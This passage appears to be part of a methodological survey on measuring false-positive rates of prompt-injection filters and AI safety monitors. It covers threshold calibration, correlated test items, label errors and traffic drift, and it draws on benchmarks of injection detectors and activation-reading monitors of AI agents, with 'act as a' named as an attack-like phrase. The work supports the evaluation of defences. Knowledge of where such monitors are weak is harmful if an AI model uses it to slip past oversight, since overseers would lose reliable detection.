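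This remedy removes the bias from the measurement, but it doesn't ensure that the FPR is low, and it leaves fewer items for the measurement. If a team splits 100 benign prompts in half and sets the threshold at the top score in the first half, the true FPR averages 2.0% and could be anywhere from 0.05% to 7.1%. The second half can measure it only in steps of 2 percentage points. If the team dislikes the result, moves the threshold and measures again on the same 50 prompts, the new threshold depends on those prompts too.

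Jacob and colleagues set their thresholds on the evaluation data, but write that they should have used their validation data and recommend that others do so. Their validation set had about 1,000 examples, roughly half of them benign. That is enough to set a rough threshold for a 1% FPR but not for their lowest targets, because even a threshold set at the highest of 500 benign scores has an average true FPR of 0.2%.

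A team without spare data can still limit its freedom to choose a threshold. *Standardization of ELISA protocols for serosurveys of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* describes one way to do this for antibody tests. The researchers noted that exact binomial intervals require an independent data set for setting the threshold. They did not have one, so they considered only thresholds at the mean of the negative samples plus a whole number of standard deviations. They describe the resulting intervals as approximately accurate.

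### Thresholds with a safety margin

A team can also choose a stricter threshold that will probably keep the true FPR below the limit. Tong, Feng and Li derive a rule for this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016). Neyman–Pearson classification means catching as many positives as possible while keeping one type of error below a set limit.

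They first show the problem in a simulation of 1,000 data sets, each with 1,000 points from two overlapping normal distributions. For each data set, they chose the lowest threshold that kept the observed error at or below 5%. The true error was below 5% in only about half of the data sets. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the error over five parts of the data, did no better.

Their rule uses the beta result above. For a limit α and an accepted risk δ, the team takes the largest rank k for which

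$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n-j} \le \delta$$

and flags only inputs that score above the k-th highest benign score. The true FPR then exceeds α in at most a share δ of repeated calibrations. The benign items must not have been part of the detector's training data. For a limit of 1% and a risk of 5%, the rule gives these ranks, with the TPR from the normal-curve example at each threshold's average FPR:

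| Benign items | Usual rank for 1% | Rank with the safety margin | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1st | none possible | – |
| 300 | 3rd | 1st | 61% |
| 1,000 | 10th | 5th | 66% |
| 10,000 | 100th | 84th | 73% |

The TPR at a true FPR of exactly 1% is 75%, so the guarantee costs 14 points with 300 benign items and 2 points with 10,000. The smallest usable sets are the same as for a claim based on zero flags: 299 items for a limit of 1%, 59 for 5% and 29 for 10%. (Tong and colleagues print 45 for the last case, which is the number for a 5% limit and a 10% risk.)

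*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies this kind of rule to monitors that read the internal activations of the model behind an AI agent. One test had only 23 independent safe cases, too few to certify a threshold even for a 10% limit, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao reports this as an abstention rather than an FPR of zero. In another test, on AgentDojo, 100 cases were enough to certify a threshold for the 10% limit, but the monitor then raised false alarms on 14 of 75 new cases (18.7%). Gao calculates that chance would produce 14 or more only 0.17% of the time. The new cases probably differed from the calibration cases, and no rule based on ranks protects against that.

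A certified threshold can also be of little use. At the 5% limit, the same monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 2 of 38 cases with an unsafe action, despite an AUC of 0.80.

### Guarantees on average

Conformal methods offer a weaker guarantee and need fewer items. They compare each new input with a calibration set of benign items. In Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, low scores are suspicious. With the scores reversed to match the filter here, the p-value of an input with score s is

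$$\frac{1 + \text{number of benign scores that are at least } s}{n+1}$$

and the detector flags the input if this is at most α. With 50 benign prompts the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or 2.0%, so a filter with a 1% limit would never flag anything. It needs at least 99 prompts.

If the new prompt and the calibration prompts come from the same source, the chance of flagging a benign prompt is at most α. That chance is an average over all the calibration sets a team might have drawn, and Bates and colleagues stress that this may not satisfy a team that has only one set. The true FPR for a single set again follows a beta distribution, with k equal to (n + 1)α rounded down. With 100 items and a 10% limit, the true FPR exceeds 15% about 6% of the time. With 1,600 items and a 1% limit, it still exceeds 1.5% about 3% of the time.

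They therefore construct larger p-values that, with a chosen probability, are valid for the team's own calibration set and at every threshold at once. With 1,000 items and a probability of 90%, an ordinary p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038, and the smallest possible value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. The detector misses more attacks, but the team can look at the whole ROC curve before choosing a threshold, whereas the safety-margin rule requires a limit fixed in advance.

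Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply similar guarantees to a monitor that checks a language model's output while the model is writing. A separate verifier model scores the safety of the text after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a threshold. A false alarm at any step counts as an error for the whole output. They compare two ways of choosing the threshold from n safe outputs. The first, conformal risk control (CRC), picks the most sensitive threshold for which

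$$\frac{\text{false alarms} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The first method keeps the FPR below α on average, and for yes-or-no errors it gives the same cut-off as the ordinary conformal p-value. The second method is stricter and usually needs more data. It requires an upper confidence bound on the FPR to be below α, so it limits the risk for the team's own calibration set. Its bound also works for errors that vary in size, but for simple false alarms the exact binomial sum from Tong and colleagues is at least as tight.

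In tests on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations, both methods kept false alarms within their guarantees. In most tests they caught roughly as many failures as a more complex system that estimates separate score distributions for every step, and they caught them earlier. According to *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the work, the CRC monitor with a false-alarm limit of 20% caught about 80% of one model's wrong solutions, as did the complex system, but only about 32% of harmful conversations in one data set, compared with about 54% for the complex system. Schirmer and colleagues point out that such a monitor can only be as good as its verifier's scores. One of their experiments uses limits of 5% to 50%, far looser than the 1% or 0.1% at which researchers compare prompt filters.

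### Rank corrections and extrapolation

The k-th highest of n benign scores has an observed FPR of k/n but an average true FPR of k/(n + 1), so the observed rate is slightly too high as a label for that threshold. Berlin corrects for this when building a scale that converts scores into false-positive rates. The correction uses a standard approximation to the median of the true FPR:

$$\frac{k-0.3175}{n+0.365}$$

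For an FPR of 0.1% on 50,000 benign items, k is 50. The correction changes the rate by about 0.6% of its value, while sampling noise is about 28% in either direction. In Berlin's simulations, the correction removed the bias in the median but hardly reduced the typical error. Both the correction and the noise are larger when the threshold is one of the highest scores in a small set. If it is the highest of 100 scores, the median true FPR is 0.69% instead of the nominal 1%, and the upper end of the 95% range is more than 100 times the lower end. Reducing that spread requires more benign items.

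Setting a sound threshold for an FPR below 1/n also requires more items. Berlin's software extrapolates such thresholds by drawing a straight line through the two lowest observed points, but Berlin warns that they are not new statistical evidence and recommends a larger benign set. In the running example, the two highest benign scores are 0.96, at an observed FPR of 2%, and 0.88, at 4%. A straight line through these points puts the threshold for an FPR of 0.1% at 1.036, which is above the highest score the filter can give.

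## Related items, repeated runs and wrong labels

Suppose the team built its 50 benign prompts from ten templates, with five wordings of each. If the filter flags one wording of a template, it will probably flag some of the others. The 50 prompts therefore provide less information about the filter than 50 unrelated prompts would, so the binomial intervals are too narrow.

### Effective sample size

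Let ρ be the correlation between the filter's verdicts on two wordings of the same template. If the filter flags one wording, it flags the other with probability p + ρ(1 − p), where p is the FPR. With an FPR of 4% and ρ = 0.5, that probability is 52%, compared with 4% for an unrelated prompt.

For n items in equal groups of m, this correlation increases the variance of the observed rate:

$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr)$$

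The factor in brackets is the design effect, a term from survey sampling that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits to Kish. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would carry as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.5, the 50 prompts are worth 50/3, or about 17. Putting the effective sample size into Wilson's formula, with the observed rate still at 4%, gives a rough idea of the damage:

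| ρ | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.1% to 13.5% |
| 0.2 | 28 | 0.8% to 18% |
| 0.5 | 17 | 0.5% to 25% |
| 0.8 | 12 | 0.4% to 30% |

Writing more wordings of each template hardly helps. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of templates divided by ρ, so even a thousand wordings of each of the ten templates would count as no more than 20 independent prompts. Forty new templates with one wording each would add 40 to the effective sample size.

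The same discount applies to claims based on zero flags, such as ruling out a 1% rate, which takes 299 clean results. Kaur (2026) finds in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough to support such a claim about harmful output if the trials are approximately independent. If a set of that size consisted of 104 templates in five wordings each, with ρ = 0.5, it would be equivalent to about 173 independent prompts, well short of 299.

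### Groups in published benign sets

One part of PIDS-Bench tests whether changing a prompt's format causes a detector to make mistakes. Shire and Kim took 333 benign prompts and made three versions of each by wrapping it as a JSON value, padding it with surrounding text, or adding a prefix that resembles a system prompt. If ρ is 0.5, the resulting 999 benign rows carry as much information as about 500 independent ones, and if the detector always treats the three versions alike, they carry only as much as 333. Reporting a separate rate for each transformation avoids this problem because each original prompt then appears only once per rate.

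The 333 prompts also come from the benchmark's hard-benign set, so the results on the two sets are related. Shire and Kim describe the sets as disjoint, but they checked for overlap by exact text matching, which misses prompts they had edited.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) give a more thorough account of such relationships in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. The Model Context Protocol is a 2024 standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. The two researchers audited the tests of CASCADE, their own defence against injections that arrive through such tools. Their collection has 5,000 records, 1,521 of them benign. They found that 3,281 of the 5,000 records consist of a fixed wrapper around another text, which in nearly all cases is also a separate record in the collection. Grouping every text with its copies and wrapped versions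 leaves at most 1,286 independent units.

They then calculated intervals for the FPR in two ways, with Wilson's formula and by resampling whole groups. Comparing the widths gives a rough effective sample size for the 1,521 benign records:

| | FPR | Wilson interval | Interval from whole groups | Implied effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule engine alone | 6.05% | 5.0% to 7.4% | 4.0% to 8.2% | about 500 |
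| Pipeline | 11.70% | 10.2% to 13.4% | 9.6% to 13.9% | about 860 |

Both rows use the same records, so the difference must come from the detectors. The rule engine gave the same verdict to both members of all 747 benign pairs of a text and its wrapped form, so the wrapped copies added no new information about it. The pipeline gave the two members different verdicts in 144 of the pairs. The effective sample size of a benign set therefore depends on the detector, and a value of ρ estimated for one detector may be badly wrong for another.

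Derived items can also change the rate itself. The pipeline flagged 21% of the 747 benign texts when they stood alone and only 3% when they were wrapped. Its FPR on distinct texts without wrappers is 21.1%, so the overall figure of 11.70% depends heavily on the decision to add wrapped copies. Correcting the interval would not reveal this effect.

### Repeated runs

Running the same prompts again also produces more rows. The extra rows add no information if the filter always gives the same text the same score, but detectors built on language models can vary. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran a language model as a reviewer at temperature 0, a setting meant to minimise randomness, and it still gave different verdicts within 23 of 360 groups of identical texts.

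Suppose the team runs such a detector five times on its 50 prompts and gets 11 flags in 250 verdicts, or 4.4%. The rate can now move in steps of 0.4 points instead of 2, but the team has still seen only 50 prompts. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. With n items and R runs of each,

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)$$

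where σ_b² is the variance between items in their chance of being flagged and μ_w is the average variance between runs of one item. More runs shrink only the second term.

Zhou and colleagues measured variation between problems and between repeated runs of the same problem for 16 language models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. Treating the 495 runs under one prompt as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems of the same kind. For the 99 fixed problems, the same intervals were about twice as wide as necessary because this method treated differences in difficulty as random noise. Averaged over the models, about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs, so repetition could remove little noise. For the median model, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for new problems by at most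 14%.

These figures come from one benchmark at a fairly low temperature, and repeated runs would help more for a detector with many borderline verdicts. But most benign prompts are probably far from a usable detector's threshold, so the pattern for detectors may well be similar. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports comparable limits for language models that rate the same item repeatedly. Extrapolating from ten ratings, it estimates that even unlimited repeats would be worth only 1.04 to 3.13 independent ratings, depending on the model and set-up.

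Repeating runs does make sense when new items are expensive. Zhou and colleagues calculate that a second run is worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, and a benign prompt that somebody has to write and check surely costs more than that. They recommend doing two or three runs, mainly to learn how much the verdicts vary, and spending the rest of the budget on new problems.

The interval should then treat each prompt, with all its runs, as one unit. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses a broader unit: a prompt, its paraphrases and every response to any of them. In one of its measurements, counting the responses separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

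### Training seeds

Researchers who train their own detector often train it several times with different random seeds and report the mean and standard deviation. That standard deviation measures how much the results depend on chance in training. It would stay above zero even if the benign set were infinitely large, and it can be small on a tiny set if all the versions make the same mistakes.

Shire and Kim trained each of their detectors five times and report the uncertainty from both the training runs and the choice of prompts. For one detector on 872 benign prompts from public collections, the FPR had a standard deviation of 5.3 points between training runs. Resampling the prompts gave an interval of 28.8% to 34.2% for the five-run average, or a standard error of about 1.4 points. They write that the two agree, but the standard deviation between runs is nearly four times the standard error.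 Training the detector once more could easily produce an FPR outside that interval.

A company that deploys one trained model needs the FPR of that model, with an interval based on the prompts. The average over five training runs describes the training method and may not match the FPR of any of the five detectors.

### Ways to account for groups

The simplest remedy is to reduce each group to one result. For repeated runs, this is the average across each prompt's runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating the standard error from these averages instead of from all the answers pooled. For templates, the team can calculate the share of wordings flagged in each, or choose one wording per template at random before the test. It should not count a template as flagged whenever any of its wordings is, because that measures a different and higher rate.

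A clustered standard error keeps all the items but adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in g}(x_i - \hat p)\Bigr)^2}$$

Here x_i is 1 if the filter flags item i and 0 otherwise. If the errors in a group tend to occur together, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows.

The bootstrap can also account for groups if it draws whole groups with replacement. The Python library *evalci* (2026) has a function for this. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, used this kind of bootstrap to compare detectors of faulty actions by AI agents. Their 4,147 recorded steps came from only 96 tasks, so they resampled the tasks 10,000 times, keeping each task's steps together.

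A hierarchical model gives every template its own FPR and assumes that these rates come from a common distribution. If that distribution is Beta(a, b), the correlation within a template is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{a+b+1}$$

The model jointly estimates the average rate and how much it varies between templates. Bowyer and colleagues found this general type of model reliable for clustered questions.

All of these methods require a record of which items belong together. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş had to reconstruct theirs from the texts because nobody had kept the script that produced the wrapped copies. The choice of group also depends on what the team wants to generalise to. *GYROval* cites work by Abadie and others showing that the way a sample was drawn, rather than correlation alone, determines the clustering. The template is the right unit if another team would have written ten different ones,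 but not if these ten are the only message formats the product will ever send, because then they are not a sample from a larger set.

### When there are few groups

Each method works poorly with ten templates, and two flags are too few to show how strongly errors cluster. If both flagged prompts come from one template, the clustered standard error is 3.8 points, compared with 2.8 under independence, so the correction at least moves it in the right direction. If they come from different templates, the clustered standard error is 2.5 points, so the correction makes the result look more precise than it would if the prompts were unrelated.

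Resampling whole templates gives an interval of 0% to 12% in the first case and 0% to 10% in the second. Both upper ends are below the 13.5% that Wilson's formula gives for independent prompts. Resampling draws only from the ten templates in the set, so it cannot include a new template that the filter would flag in every wording.

Using one wording per template allows an exact binomial interval but leaves only ten items. If the filter flags none of them, the upper bound on its false-positive rate is 25.9%.

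A hierarchical model uses all 50 prompts but needs information about ρ that the data may not contain. When no prompt is flagged, the 95% upper bound is 5.8% if ρ is 0, 12.6% if ρ is 0.5 (with beta-distributed template rates) and 25.9% if ρ is 1. Zero flags is consistent with all three values of ρ, so the bound depends largely on which value the analyst assumes. The team should therefore report the bound under several values.

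Even forty groups can be too few for the usual normal approximation. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, compare different ways of organising an AI agent, treating each task as a group that contains all its repeated runs. They checked their intervals on simulated data with forty groups, in four settings without any real effect. The aim was for ten bounds to hold jointly 95% of the time:

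| Method | Joint coverage with 40 groups |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 90.55% to 93.50% |
| The same with a common adjustment based on the t distribution | 93.75% to 95.20% |
| Separate t bounds with a Bonferroni correction | 96.40% to 97.55% |

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% risk among the ten claims. It kept the coverage above 95% in every setting. But in a test with forty groups, reweighted to be equivalent to about 20, it detected a true difference of ten points only 3.9% of the time, compared with 11% for the normal approximation. Xu and colleagues conclude that more random seeds on the same tasks can't replace independent groups.

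Their audit concerns differences in success rates, which these methods handle more easily than a rate close to zero. *GYROval* cites a conventional minimum of about 50 groups for clustered standard errors, and notes that with 11 to 20 groups, a test with a nominal 5% error rate wrongly rejects 8% to 12% of the time. Even 50 groups may not be enough for low false-positive rates, since most groups will contain no flags. A team with too few groups will gain far more from adding new templates than from using a better formula.

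### Wrong labels

Some items in a benign set may really be harmful. If their share is e, the rate the team observes is

$$\text{observed rate} = (1-e)\cdot\text{FPR} + e\cdot\text{TPR}$$

because every harmful item that the detector correctly catches looks like a false positive.

Consider 1,000 "benign" prompts of which ten are in fact attacks, so e is 1%. A filter with a true FPR of 0.5% and a TPR of 75% will flag about five of the 990 harmless prompts and seven or eight of the ten attacks. The observed rate is about 1.25%, and most of it consists of correct decisions. Now suppose a new version is better in both respects:

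| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True FPR | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| TPR | 75% | 95% |
| Observed rate, with 1% of labels wrong | 1.25% | 1.25% |

The test can't distinguish the two. A larger set with the same share of wrong labels would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. If the team knew e and the TPR, it could solve the equation for the FPR, but in practice it knows both only roughly. The mislabelled attacks are also likely to be unusual, so the TPR on them may differ from the TPR on an ordinary attack set.

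The label audit of PIDS-Bench suggests how well researchers can estimate e. The first author checked 200 rows of the hard-benign set, and a second annotator labelled the same rows without seeing the first author's labels or any detector's output. They agreed on whether the row was benign in 199 of the 200 cases. The exception was a refusal message from a content-moderation system. Shire and Kim take this disagreement as a label-error rate of 0.5%, with a Wilson interval of 0.1% to 2.8%.

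But two annotators can agree that a row is wrongly in the set, so their disagreement rate does not measure label error. The first author judged three rows not clearly benign, and since the two annotators disagreed on only one row, the second must have rejected at least two of those three. Three of 200 is 1.5%, with an interval of 0.5% to 4.3%, which seems a better estimate of e. An error rate this small hardly matters for PIDS-Bench, where the detectors' rates on the hard-benign set are 15% or more. For a detector with an FPR near 1%, however, an audit of 200 rows could not rule out that label errors account for every flag.

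Shire and Kim also argue, almost correctly, that wrong labels in a benign set can only raise the measured FPR. But if the detector misses the mislabelled attacks, they enlarge the denominator without adding flags, and the measured FPR falls to (1 − e) times the true one, where e is the fraction of the set that is mislabelled. When e is 1.5%, the reduction is negligible.

Label errors matter most when the measured rate is very low. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a language model's internal activations while the model writes. The team let the model answer questions from five collections of ordinary material, such as school mathematics and programming exercises, and counted every alarm as false. With the larger of two models, the average FPR for responses was 0.01%. Ant Group calls such figures "apparent FPRs" because nobody had fully checked the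 collections, and a few of the questions or answers may have been unsafe. It adds that the true rates may be slightly lower, but at 0.01%, a single unsafe answer in 10,000 could account for the whole figure.

At such rates, reading the flagged items is more efficient than auditing a random sample. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş read eight of CASCADE's false positives, drawn at random from the 143 records labelled benign that the pipeline flagged and the rule engine did not. The labels came unchecked from the source collections. Four of the eight records were plainly harmless, including a question about how to repair a cracked pipe. One asked for software to hijack a vehicle's control system, so the pipeline had correctly flagged a mislabelled record. Another asked for sexually explicit fiction, which the labels were not designed to cover. They note that eight records are too few to estimate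 a rate. An exact interval for one wrong label in eight runs from 0.3% to 53%.

If the reviewer checks only the flagged items, every label change lowers the FPR. A developer looking for reasons to relabel false positives will probably find some. The reviewer should therefore work from a written definition of "benign" and see the flagged items mixed with unflagged ones, without knowing which were flagged. This takes little work in the running example. If one of the two flagged prompts turns out to be an attack, the result becomes 1 of 49, or 2.0%, and the team should report both the original and the corrected count.

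One wrong label can also produce several wrong rows when items are related. In Shire and Kim's main collection, for example, each paraphrase inherits the label of its original. If one of the ten templates in the running example is really an attack, e is 10%, and a filter with a TPR of 75% would have a measured FPR of about 7.5% even if it never flagged a harmless prompt.

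## From a benign set to real traffic

Even with correct labels and independent items, an interval applies only to the population from which the tester drew the benign set. Suppose the team in the running example wrote its 50 prompts to resemble attacks, then wrote another 4,950 in the same way. If the filter flagged 200 of the 5,000, the rate would still be 4%, and the Wilson interval would shrink from 1.1–13.5% to 3.5–4.6%. The team would know much more precisely how often the filter flags prompts written to resemble attacks, but it would have learned almost nothing about how often the filter flags its users' requests, because few of those may look like the 5,000.

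### Three kinds of benign prompts in PIDS-Bench

Shire and Kim measured false positives on three kinds of benign prompts and found that the rate depended heavily on where the prompts came from.

The ordinary prompts are the 1,848 benign items in the benchmark's main test data. Most came from four public collections of instructions and conversations, including Stanford Alpaca and Dolly-15K, and the rest came from templates. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini rewrote the collected prompts one to three times, and the benchmark contains only the rewritten versions. Shire and Kim accepted the original labels for these prompts and audited them less closely than the labels in the hard-benign set.

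Of the 872 externally sourced hard-benign prompts, 664 come from the chatbot conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, 140 from OpenAssistant and 68 from Dolly-15K. Shire and Kim used a topic filter to select prompts about subjects such as security, prompt design and system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). When selecting prompts, they did not check whether any detector flagged them.

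The 600 authored prompts followed written guidelines. Each had to contain features common in attacks, such as references to system prompts or phrasing that sounds like an instruction, but no attempt to manipulate the model.

The most accurate detector that Shire and Kim trained is a version of DeBERTa, a language model from Microsoft. These are its false-positive rates at a threshold of 0.5, averaged over five training runs:

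| Benign prompts | Items | FPR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,848 | 1.2% | 0.7% to 1.6% |
| Externally sourced, security-related | 872 | 31.4% | 28.8% to 34.2% |
| Authored to resemble attacks | 600 | 48.1% | 44.7% to 51.5% |

All three intervals are fairly narrow, yet the highest rate is almost 40 times the lowest. Sampling error explains very little of that difference.

The rate for the whole hard-benign set, 38%, is the average of 31.4% and 48.1%, weighted 872 to 600. The weighting can determine which of two detectors has the lower rate. ProtectAI v2 flagged 8.3% of the externally sourced prompts and 41.0% of the authored ones, while Llama Guard 3-1B, a general safety classifier from Meta, flagged 23.7% and 9.7%. Llama Guard's rate on the whole set was lower, 18.0% against 21.6%. If authored prompts had made up less than about a third of the set, ProtectAI would have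 had the lower rate.

DeBERTa's flag rate also varied among the externally sourced prompts. It flagged 37.0% of those from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 18.3% of those from OpenAssistant and 4.7% of those from Dolly-15K. It flagged 59.1% of the prompts with an explicit instruction-like construction, such as "act as a", compared with 24.7% of the others.

Raising the threshold does not solve the problem, because many of the wrongly flagged prompts have very high scores. In one training run, 32% of the hard-benign prompts scored at least 0.9. Shire and Kim tried thresholds across the whole range and found none that kept F1 on the main test data at 0.95 or above while flagging no more than 10% of the externally sourced prompts. Among thresholds that met the F1 requirement, the lowest flagging rate on those prompts averaged 22.6%.

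They also retrained the detector with 419 additional benign prompts containing security-related language. The FPR fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the authored prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the prompts sourced from public collections. The rate for the whole set fell from 38% to 18%. The new training prompts resembled the authored part of the test, so a developer who looked only at the total would have badly overestimated the benefit to users.

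### Weighting each kind by its share of traffic

If a team knows the FPR for each kind of benign input and how common each kind is, it can calculate the overall rate. Let w_k be the share of benign traffic that is of kind k:

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{traffic}} = \sum_k w_k\,\text{FPR}_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

Suppose a product's benign traffic consists only of prompts like the ordinary ones and prompts like the externally sourced ones. DeBERTa's expected FPR would then be:

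| Share of security-related prompts | Calculation | FPR in traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 × 1.24% + 0.01 × 31.44% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 0.90 × 1.24% + 0.10 × 31.44% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 0.50 × 1.24% + 0.50 × 31.44% | 16.3% |

The first row might describe a general chatbot and the last a tool for security staff, but these are guesses. Outsiders rarely know the shares, and developers often don't either.

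Shire and Kim do not treat their hard-benign rates as predictions for deployment. Such predictions would require either live traffic with verified labels or an estimate of how common security-related language is in the application, and the paper provides neither.

The share usually matters more than the size of the benign set. If the shares are known exactly and the sets are independent, the variance of the weighted rate is

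$$\text{Var} = \sum_k w_k^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}_k(1-\text{FPR}_k)}{n_k}$$

If exactly 10% of traffic is security-related, the FPR estimated from DeBERTa's two test sets is uncertain by about 0.5 percentage points either way. Ten times as many externally sourced prompts would reduce this only to about 0.4 points, since most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the ordinary prompts. But if the team knows only that the security-related share is between 5% and 20%, the FPR could be anything from 2.8% to 7.3%, even before allowing for sampling error.

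Estimating the share is much easier than building a hard-benign set. The team could take 400 random benign requests from its logs and sort them by topic. If 40 were security-related, the Wilson interval for the share would be 7.4% to 13.3%, which corresponds to an FPR of 3.5% to 5.3%. The team should sort the requests using the benign set's definition of "security-related", or the rate and the share will describe different groups of requests.

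The calculation also assumes that the rate for each kind is the same in the product. With a 10% share, the FPR would be 4.8% if the product's security questions resembled those from LMSYS-Chat-1M, but only 1.6% if they resembled those from Dolly-15K. Using narrower kinds would help, but it requires more items and estimates of more shares.

The false-positive rate can also be acceptable overall but too high for some users. In the 10% row, security-related requests make up a tenth of traffic but account for about three quarters of the false positives. Someone who sends only such requests would see a rate of about 31%, compared with 4.3% overall.

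### Benign sets that are too easy

A hard-benign set usually overstates the false-positive rate in ordinary use, while an easy set understates it. SkillFortify, for example, flagged none of 270 generated skills, but Bhardwaj acknowledges that real skills that run interpreters or contact the network would be a harder test.

Suppose a fifth of real benign skills are of this kind and the scanner flags 10% of them. Its FPR on real benign skills would then be at least 2%, which is above the 1.1% upper bound from the test because the test effectively gave this kind a weight of zero. Without any data on that fifth, the team could rule out only rates above about 21% (0.8 × 1.1% + 0.2 × 100%). Testing another thousand generated skills would barely lower that figure.

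PIDS-Bench's ordinary prompts may also be too easy. The detectors trained on prompts from the same collections, rewritten by the same model. Shire and Kim therefore also tested two of their detectors on 250 benign texts from each of four specialised fields, using collections that appear nowhere else in the benchmark. DistilBERT is a smaller language model, and the other detector works from the frequencies of words and word pairs:

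| Benign texts | DistilBERT | Word-frequency detector |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Financial | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Programming | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| Legal | 25.4% | 25.2% |

The legal texts come from a collection of cases before the European Court of Human Rights. DistilBERT's false-positive rate on them had a standard deviation of 19.8 points across training runs, while the other detector gives the same result every time. A law firm that relied on the rate for ordinary prompts (2.5% for DistilBERT and 5.1% for the other detector) could badly underestimate its false positives. Its calculation would need a separate term for legal text, and testing only on security-related prompts would not have revealed that.

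### Drift after the test

Even if a test was representative at the time, the rate in use can change later, because either the shares in the formula or the rates within each kind can drift. If a company opened its chatbot to software developers and security-related prompts rose from 1% to 10% of benign traffic, DeBERTa's FPR would rise from 1.5% to 4.3% with no change to the detector.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured the second kind of drift for images. Their detector looks for adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier err. They set its thresholds on clean images, then added random noise to other benign images. They kept only the noisy images that the classifier still labelled as before, so the noise was harmless.

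| Noise magnitude (out of 255) | Threshold set for 1% FPR | Threshold set for 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9% | 4.8% |
| 8 | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| 32 | 12.4% | 17.5% |

Light noise made little difference. Under the heaviest noise, the FPR rose to 3.5 times its intended value at the 5% threshold and more than 12 times at the 1% threshold. A strict threshold lies far out in the tail of the clean scores, where a moderate shift in scores can multiply the small number of images that exceed it. Drift is therefore a greater risk for teams that need a very low FPR.

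In a second experiment, Yun and colleagues set a 5% threshold on 5,000 clean images and tested it on 5,000 others. The detector flagged 279 of them, or 5.58%, with a Wilson interval of 5.0% to 6.3%. They then applied the same threshold to altered images:

| Alteration | FPR with the original threshold | FPR after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |
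| Blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |

The result on clean images was precise and close to the target, but no one could have predicted the last two rows from it. Yun and colleagues set the threshold with a conformal rule, whose guarantee does not cover such shifts. Recalibrating on altered images brought the rate back to about 5% in every case.

Recalibration requires benign data from the new conditions that covers more than one kind of change. In a related analysis across twelve combinations of data set and classifier, a threshold calibrated only on noisy images wrongly flagged 66% of cropped images and 54% of mirrored ones. Calibrating on all three kinds of image kept each rate between 4% and 6%. However, the resulting threshold caught 88% of attacks, compared with 96% when calibrated on cropped images alone, because it had to be more tolerant to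 cover more harmless variation.

These numbers are for image detectors, and prompt filters may drift more or less. A team can watch for drift without labels by tracking the share of all traffic its filter flags. A sudden rise may mean more false positives or more attacks, so someone still has to read some of the flagged inputs.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

An accurate FPR for real traffic still does not tell a reviewer how likely a flagged request is to be an attack. That also depends on the base rate, written π here:

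$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose the filter in the running example receives a million requests, of which one in a thousand is an attack, and that both of its test sets represent this traffic. With a TPR of 75%, it catches 750 of the 1,000 attacks. The number of false alarms among the other 999,000 requests depends on where the true FPR lies in the Wilson interval:

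| True FPR | False alarms | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% (lower end) | about 11,000 | 750 | 6.4% |
| 4% (observed) | about 40,000 | 750 | 1.8% |
| 13.5% (upper end) | about 134,000 | 750 | 0.6% |

A test on 50 benign prompts therefore leaves the number of false alarms uncertain by a factor of twelve. At the low end of that range, about one flag in sixteen is correct. The Clopper–Pearson interval extends down to an FPR of 0.5%, at which 13% of flags would be correct, so the choice of interval method matters. The uncertainty in the TPR matters much less. If the FPR is 4%, raising the TPR from 63% to 84% increases the share of correct flags only from 1.6% to 2.1%.

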